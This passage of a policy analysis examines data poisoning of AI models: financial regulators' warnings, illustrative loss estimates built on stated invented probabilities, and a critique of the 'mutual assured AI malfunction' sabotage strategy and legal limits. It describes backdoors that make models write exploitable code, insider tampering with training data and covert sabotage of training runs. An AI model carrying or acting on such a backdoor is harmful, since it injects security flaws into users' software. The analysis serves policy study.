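Regulators have named data poisoning as a threat but have written much more about firms' dependence on a few suppliers. According to Payment Expert (2025), the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes poisoning as one of the ways AI adds to cyber risk.

*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a June consultation report from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), also lists poisoning among attacks on financial firms. The FSB, which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, describes attackers who add biased or incorrect data so that a model gradually gets worse. It does not mention backdoors or give an example of a real attack. The final version of the report came out on 15 October, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

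One poisoned model could affect many firms if they depend on the same supplier. Funcas' *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) cites Bank of England figures from 2024 showing that the three largest suppliers provided 44% of the outside AI models used by UK financial firms, up from 18% in 2022. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026), the IMF warns that trouble at one important supplier of cloud services, data or models could disrupt many institutions at once. New Zealand's central bank raised a similar concern in May 2025, according to investingLive (2025). OSFI, Canada's banking supervisor, says models are more likely to fail together if they were trained on similar data.

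However, the 44% is the share of models that come from the same suppliers, and two banks with the same supplier may use different models. Even if they use the same model, a bank that uses it to summarise documents would not suffer the same loss as one that uses it to approve payments.

Evidence that shared models move markets is also limited so far. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) found that financial firms were adopting generative AI cautiously, with apparently limited use in critical functions. It did cite a working paper that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, price volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices, which suggests that many traders rely on the same tool. But an outage is obvious to users, so the paper does not show how markets would react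 to subtly wrong answers.

Britain has given its regulators powers over suppliers critical to the financial system, but the regulators had not used these powers as of April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The government expected to decide by the end of the year which suppliers to cover first.

### A simple estimate

Neither Hershkovitz nor the FSB gives an audited loss from data poisoning, or a figure for how often it happens. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board suggested that regulators could count AI-related attacks on the financial sector by type, with poisoning as one type, but this was a proposal for collecting data and not a tally. Private figures may exist, since a company that found poison in its model would have little reason to publicise it. For now, an analyst has to work from assumptions:

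expected loss = P(enters) × P(survives) × P(unnoticed) × loss per day × days until discovery

P(enters) is the chance, over a year, that somebody tries to poison the model and gets the poison into its training data. P(survives) is the chance that poison in the data still affects the model after the rest of training. P(unnoticed) is the chance that the developer's checks then miss it. The number of days should include only those on which harm occurs. If a backdoor lies dormant for a year and then causes losses for two days before someone finds it, the figure is two.

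The probabilities in the two illustrations below are invented to show how the calculation works.

### Illustration: a lost training run

Suppose a developer trains a model like Olmo 3, which took 56 days at an average of about $49,100 a day. It discovers the poison only at the end and repeats everything. If poison has a 5% chance of entering, a 50% chance of surviving and an 80% chance of escaping early checks, then:

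0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 × $49,100 × 56 ≈ $55,000

If the attack succeeds, the developer loses the full $2.75 million. For a run that cost 100 times as much, the expected loss would be $5.5 million, and a successful attack would cost the developer $275 million.

Doubling any of the five numbers doubles the estimate, so the assumption with the widest plausible range matters most. The table changes one assumption at a time, over ranges that are rough judgements.

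| Assumption | Value used | Range | Expected loss over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison enters | 5% | 0.1% to 20% | $1,100 to $220,000 |
| It survives | 50% | 10% to 90% | $11,000 to $99,000 |
| It stays unnoticed | 80% | 50% to 95% | $34,000 to $65,000 |
| Days of training to repeat | 56 | 5 to 56 | $4,900 to $55,000 |

The damage estimate depends most on the chance that poisoned data gets into training, because nobody knows how often attackers try. Other inputs are less uncertain, since the developer can look up its daily cost and can't lose more computing time than the whole run took.

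The calculation leaves out profit from lost sales, which could exceed the cost of computing. If repeating the run delays a product that would have earned $1 million a day in profit, 56 days of delay could cost up to $56 million, about 20 times as much as the training. The actual loss would probably be lower, because some customers would wait.

### Illustration: a fault shared by many firms

Suppose that 10,000 firms use the same coding assistant, and that poisoned training data makes it write a security flaw into some of their software. Attackers exploit the flaw at 1% of the firms, and each of those 100 firms loses $20,000 a day. That comes to $2 million a day. If it takes 60 days to discover the cause, the total loss is $120 million.

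The chance of entry is again 5%, and the chance of staying unnoticed is 80%. The chance of survival is set lower this time, at 20%. In the "sleeper agents" experiment, backdoors that made models write exploitable code did survive safety training, but Hubinger and colleagues had planted them with large amounts of malicious fine-tuning data. An attacker who relies on web text may do less well:

0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8 × $2,000,000 × 60 = $960,000

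| Assumption | Value used | Range | Expected loss over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison enters | 5% | 0.1% to 20% | $19,000 to $3.8 million |
| It survives | 20% | 2% to 60% | $96,000 to $2.9 million |
| It stays unnoticed | 80% | 50% to 95% | $600,000 to $1.1 million |
| Share of firms harmed | 1% | 0.01% to 30% | $9,600 to $29 million |
| Days until discovery | 60 | 3 to 365 | $48,000 to $5.8 million |

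The share of firms harmed matters most here, ranging from one firm where attackers exploit the flaw at the low end to 3,000 at the high end. A supplier's number of customers is therefore a poor measure of the likely damage unless the analyst also knows how many of them would lose money from the fault.

Combining the highest values in the table would be a mistake, because widespread damage is usually easier to notice. If 3,000 firms each lost $20,000 a day, the total would be $60 million a day, and somebody would probably start looking for a common cause almost at once. If they found it after two days, the loss would be limited to $120 million, the same as if 100 firms had each lost $20,000 a day for 60 days.

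The average loss of $960,000 can also mislead, because with these assumptions there is a 99.2% chance of no loss and a 0.8% chance of losing $120 million. An insurer that covers many independent risks can still use the average to set premiums. A regulator may care more about the rare large loss, especially if it would hit many banks at once.

### Comparison with software failures

Past software failures give a sense of scale. In 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in minutes because of an error in its automated trading. AnalystPrep's *Artificial Intelligence and the Economy*, study material for finance exams, uses the case to warn against weak human oversight. The loss shows how quickly software can lose money when it acts without a person's approval, but only one firm's system failed, so the case does not show what happens when many firms share a fault.

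The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 is a better comparison for that. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, a company that models such losses for insurers, estimated the direct cost to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The $120 million in the illustration is about 2% of that estimate.

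A poisoned model would probably cause a much smaller daily loss than the CrowdStrike update, but the loss could continue for months. The update crashed almost every Windows computer that installed it, and the victims knew within minutes that something was wrong. A backdoor affects only those who encounter its trigger, and a planted falsehood affects only those who ask about the subject and act on the answer. The daily loss might not be smaller if an attacker could trigger a backdoor at many firms at once.

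Recovery would also differ. CrowdStrike withdrew its update in less than two hours, but many customers had to repair their computers by hand. The supplier of a poisoned model could switch its customers to an older version, if that version was clean. The Financial Stability Board warns that some AI systems can be difficult or even impossible to roll back. It advises firms that use an outside model for important work to plan how they would replace the supplier or do the work by hand. Such a plan reduces a firm's daily losses only after it discovers the fault.

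## Deciding whether sabotage between rival states would work

Stuxnet was an attempt to hold back one country's nuclear programme. Some strategists now think the threat of sabotage could stop any country from using AI to dominate the rest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is the best-known version of this argument. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

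### The argument for mutual sabotage

The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. It runs as follows:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals, and might find one that made their nuclear forces useless.
2. The likeliest route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds the next. The state might also lose control of the result.
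3. Rivals are in danger whether the project succeeds or gets out of control, so they would rather disable it than wait.
4. They have the means, because large data centres are hard to protect and AI companies are easy to spy on.
5. Every state can work this out. It expects to lose any project that aims at dominance, so it does not start one.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that starts with spying, followed by covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, then physical strikes, and finally wider hostilities. Data poisoning is a form of covert sabotage, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that insiders, perhaps under blackmail, could tamper with training data. They also point out that training runs often disappoint for ordinary reasons, which makes sabotage harder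 to recognise.

They believe this standoff already exists and needs no treaty, but they list several conditions for keeping it stable. Each side must know what the other would attack and how far it would go. Neither should put its data centres beyond the other's reach, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable. Data centres should be far from cities. Inspections should help states tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service, and controls on chips should keep large numbers of them away from reckless governments and extremists. The standoff is meant to last only until states can verify what their rivals are doing.

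The length of this list casts doubt on the claim that MAIM happens by default. Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. As a prediction, it depends on what governments believe and can do, so most of the objections below are about their beliefs and capabilities.

### A proposal to poison military AI

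*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), by the US Army lawyer Major Aaron Conti, makes the narrower proposal that the United States secretly poison the AI that rival armed forces use for reconnaissance and targeting. An enemy drone might then fail to recognise American vehicles. The paper was published by the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, but the views are Conti's own, not the Army's.

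Conti would run these operations as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a formal decision by the president and notice to Congress. He thinks recruiting an engineer inside the rival's programme would have the best chance of success but also the highest risk. Poisoned data could also enter through a laboratory, a military contractor or a store of training data. The operation could add it slowly, in small amounts, or use it to plant a backdoor.

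He acknowledges several drawbacks. Rivals could do the same to the United States, which he considers particularly exposed because its forces rely on open, commercial and foreign datasets. A poisoned weapon might kill civilians, and its owner could then blame the Americans. The rival might also keep using a faulty system if it was still destructive enough. He accepts that poisoning would only make a mistake more likely.

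Conti promises a "decisive asymmetric advantage" but cites no experiment on a military system or past operation of this kind. He also calls poisoning relatively cheap, which is hard to reconcile with his view that the surest method is to recruit an engineer inside a hostile military programme. The proposal is plausible for a classifier trained on a modest set of labelled pictures, where a few hundred altered examples can matter. But MAIM requires stopping a rival from building a more powerful AI, and a poisoned classifier would not do that.

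### Whether a lead in AI would be decisive

States would have little reason to risk an attack if a rival could not turn an AI lead into dominance. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a lead would grow large enough for that. They estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote, and thought it could stay close by stealing American models. A country could also protect its nuclear forces well enough to strike back even if it never caught up in AI.

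Hendrycks and Khoja replied to this and other criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They argue that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap, because automated researchers would work much faster than people. As evidence they quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who expect something like this. Those executives have a commercial interest in the claim, so their expectations are weak evidence that it will happen. The same expectations are better evidence of how governments will behave, since a government may not want to stake its security on the companies being wrong.

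### Seeing what a rival is doing

A state has to know when a rival is making a bid for dominance. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, gives four reasons why this is difficult:

- Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing than they expected.
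- A breakthrough may come too quickly for anyone to respond.
- The work is spread over many companies and sites.
- Spying to measure a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its secrets, so the monitoring can itself cause a crisis.

An agency can therefore miss a real threat or raise a false alarm. Suppose a rival has 1,000 AI projects, of which 50 are bids for dominance. Analysts recognise 90% of those, but also mistake 10% of the others for one:

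correct alarms = 50 × 0.9 = 45

false alarms = 950 × 0.1 = 95

In this invented example, about two thirds of the alarms are false, even though the analysts judge 90% of the projects correctly. When real threats are rare, most of even a good agency's alarms will be false, and under MAIM each false alarm could lead to an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their inspection proposals would reduce the danger. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it doesn't show that states could see well enough for the threats to work. Part of the proposed solution is to have AI systems inspect data centres without revealing secrets, an idea Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call speculative.

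The disagreement about speed is harder to settle because nobody has observed a full recursion, so all the estimates are guesses. Arnold worries about a breakthrough that takes minutes, hours or days. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis, another critic, suggests days to weeks, while most projections give months to years. If those projections are right, a rival might have time to notice and act.

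### Where the red line would be

AI development has no moment as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney compare it to slicing a salami, because a state can advance in steps so small that none of them seems worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at recursion: rivals should disrupt a project if a huge fleet of AI systems is building the next generation with no people involved. They also say deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have hinted that a very destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has shut down the country's power grid.

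A vague red line probably works for attacks on a power grid, because everyone agrees that a national blackout would cross it. There is no such agreement about AI research, which companies can automate one task at a time. A rival would have to decide whether automating half or nine tenths of the work was too much, and find a way to measure it from outside. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to settle such questions through continuing talks, with small acts of sabotage as a warning if talks fail. But a developer may not recognize covert sabotage as a warning, because it could blame a bad training run on an ordinary problem such as a poorly chosen learning rate.

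### Dispersed and hardened projects

Sabotage might also only delay the project rather than stop it. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state can rebuild a data centre, move training elsewhere, divide it among several sites or put it underground.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider hardening data centres impractical. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Insiders and hackers could still reach it, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years. The two sides disagree less than they seem to here, because both describe sabotage that delays a rival. A six-month delay might be enough if the rival is only six months ahead, but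 the saboteur may have to repeat the sabotage.

Under MAIM, states would leave their AI projects vulnerable, but some researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, want nearly the opposite. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less and be less tempting. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers resilience, together with mutual restraint, to threats of preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, warn that rivals could see some kinds of hardening as a drastic escalation.

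Cold War history supports both positions. The superpowers limited their missile defences, but they hid missiles in submarines so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. A well-protected AI project is like the submarines in that it gives rivals less reason to attack early, but like missile defences in that it gives its owner more freedom to pursue dominance. Resilience therefore seems safer for ordinary commercial AI than for a secret project to build superintelligence, if rivals can tell the two apart.

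### Retaliation, and whether the threat would deter anyone

The victim of sabotage may retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 policy document in which the US declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case their threat to attack a US data centre would not be credible.

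The false alarms make this worse. An attack is worthwhile for the saboteur only if:

P(threat is real) × P(sabotage works) × harm prevented > expected cost of retaliation

In the example above, about 32% of alarms are real. If sabotage works half the time, the left side is 16% of the harm prevented, so the state would have to consider its rival's dominance more than six times as bad as the retaliation it expects. A government that believes its survival is at stake might well believe this, but only if the retaliation falls short of nuclear war.

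Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the prospect of losing a project to sabotage can itself deter a state, so MAIM does not depend on retaliation, as MAD does, or on knowing who carried out an attack. They also expect governments to come to see a bid for superintelligence as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. Their reply explains how an anonymous threat might work, but it does little to address the saboteur's fear of retaliation. Starting with milder sabotage helps only if both sides agree on which actions are mild.

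A RAND team, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, and a state that ignores the threat and suffers sabotage also loses its programme. It may as well try. In symbols, let G be what the state would gain from dominance, C the extra cost of trying and being sabotaged compared with holding back, and q the chance that sabotage stops the project. The threat deters the state if:

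q × C > (1 − q) × G, which is the same as q > G ÷ (G + C)

If G is nine times C, sabotage must have more than a 90% chance of working. If C is close to zero, as in the RAND objection, sabotage must be almost certain to work. If C equals G because the state fears escalation to war, a chance just over 50% is enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even when it fails to deter. A determined rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also doubt that a state would carry on if it expected attacks to get steadily worse, which amounts to saying that C is large. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls MAIM "demonstrably false", arguing that it does not lead to a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side can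 do better by changing only its own choice. That claim is too strong, because restraint can be the better choice for some values of q, C and G in the simple calculation above, and nobody knows the real values.

### Data poisoning as the weapon

Hendrycks and colleagues list data poisoning as a way to sabotage AI projects but do not examine how suitable it is. Placing poisoned data on the public web would be a poor way to sabotage such a project.

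Poisoned data is hard to aim at a single rival. Developers in many countries train on Common Crawl, so a state that poisons pages in it may also poison the models of its own companies and its allies. Writing the poison in the rival's language would help only to a limited extent, because American models have apparently also trained on Chinese state media. The state could give its own companies a list of pages to remove, but the secret would be hard to keep once many engineers had the list. Warning allies would make it even harder to keep, but without a warning their models would be exposed.

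A backdoor can be more selective, since the trigger might appear only in software that the rival uses. The poisoned agent described earlier responded to a file path containing one company's name. But everyone who trained on the same data would still have the backdoor, and anyone who discovered the trigger could use it. Because a backdoor leaves the model as capable as before, it would not by itself slow a race to superintelligence, though it might help a state disrupt a rival's weapon during a war, as Conti wants. To slow the race, the saboteur would have to degrade the model's general performance. Filling even 1% of a large corpus with poisoned documents would take tens of millions of them, and might achieve little.

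The timing of data poisoning also makes it a poor deterrent. The poison has to be online before a crawler visits and before the developer finalizes its training data. If a state waits until its rival crosses a red line, the training run is probably already under way, and new web pages cannot affect it. If the state poisons the web in advance, it has attacked before any provocation and has no practical way to withdraw the poison if the rival behaves well. A backdoor could stay unused until needed, but the saboteur would then have to get the trigger into the input of a model that may run only inside a closed military network.

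Success is hard to confirm too. A saboteur can test a public chatbot by typing the trigger, but if the model is secret, it may never learn whether the developer used the poisoned pages, whether post-training removed the effect, or whether a rumoured disappointment had some other cause. The unpredictability that hides the attack from the victim also makes its result hard for the attacker to judge. A state that cannot tell whether its poison worked may feel it has to attack again by other means.

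Last, poisoning cannot deter a rival that does not know about it. Nuclear powers could test a bomb publicly and still have a usable arsenal, but if a state reveals which documents it has planted, developers can delete them and repair their models. The state might announce only that it has poisoned something, and Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a general fear of sabotage does not require anyone to identify the saboteur. But a false announcement would look the same. In the formula above, q for public poison is unknown and probably small, so a rival would have little reason to give up a project because of it.

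### Breaking into a rival's private data

Some of these problems are less serious if the saboteur gets into the rival's own data store, by hacking or through an insider. The poison then reaches mainly the intended model. The saboteur can also choose a particular training run and add the poison at a late stage, when less of it is needed and less training follows. If the access lasts, an insider may also see the test results and report whether the attack worked.

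Sabotage can still hit unintended targets when the rival publishes its models. Arnold notes that leading Chinese companies increasingly release theirs openly. A backdoor planted in one of these models could end up in products that American or European firms build on it.

A break-in doesn't remove the need for secrecy, because a saboteur who tells the rival about the poison lets it clean the data. It also adds a risk that public poison mostly avoids, because investigators may find the intruder's tools or catch the insider. A government is also likely to take a break-in at a national laboratory much more seriously than some strange web pages. Someone with that much access may have better options than poisoning, such as changing the training code or stealing the weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues put on the same level of their ladder.

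Poisoning private data is therefore more plausible as a way to delay a project than to deter one. A state might use it like any other covert operation, without expecting the rival to change its plans in response.

### What international law allows

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, considered whether the United States could lawfully poison the data that China uses to develop AI. They say they are not recommending that it do so. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* summarises their chapter, which appeared in a 2024 book.

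Corn and Jensen begin with Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. The exceptions are consent, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. They think China's AI development is extremely unlikely to count as an armed attack, so the United States could not claim self-defence. But they think data poisoning would probably not amount to force, in which case it would not need to be justified as self-defence.

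The operation could still break the rule against intervention. An act breaks this rule if it is coercive and concerns matters that a state has the right to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen say the intended result of the corruption matters most. The poisoning might be coercive if the United States wanted to dictate what China did or take away a choice that was China's to make. Whether the data is public or private may affect whether the matter is China's own to decide. They would judge each case separately because states have set few precedents. They conclude that a carefully limited operation might be lawful.

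This fits awkwardly with MAIM. A state that threatens to ruin a rival's project unless the rival abandons it is trying to change a government's decision, which is close to the ordinary meaning of coercion. By Corn and Jensen's reasoning, sabotage would probably be easier to defend legally if it were quiet and limited than if a state used it as a deterrent. Missile strikes on a data centre would plainly be force. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war, which would allow a rival to claim self-defence, but that is hard to reconcile with Corn and Jensen's view of AI development.

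Other lawyers and some governments take a stricter view, in which a cyber operation can violate a state's sovereignty without being forceful or coercive. France adopted this view in 2019, a year after Britain rejected it. Under this view, hacking into a Chinese company's servers to alter its data could be illegal whatever the purpose. It is less clear how the rule would apply to a false page on a public website, since publishing one doesn't require breaking into anything. Presidential approval of the kind Conti describes makes an operation lawful only under American law.

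### The US–China talks of autumn 2026

The United States and China continued their talks on AI risks in the autumn of 2026, but the published accounts do not mention sabotage of AI projects. On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the announcement. They are almost the same, except that the Chinese version uses "AI" where the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology.

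Neither text defines an incident. According to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the visit that the two sides had discussed uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Secret sabotage by either government fits neither category. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to cover serious accidents, such as an agent breaking into websites or shutting down a hospital. One of them, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, also included deliberate attacks that use AI, which are different from attacks on an AI project.

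Bessent described the aims again in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the governments to share methods for testing models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement limits how armed forces use AI but doesn't restrict which projects a rival may build or attack.

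The understanding that MAIM needs looks distant. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States would not allow any measure to control or stifle the technology, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The incident channel might still be useful if a large training run failed and the developer's government suspected foreign sabotage. Officials could ask the other side about the failure before retaliating, although a government that had secretly poisoned the data would presumably deny doing so.
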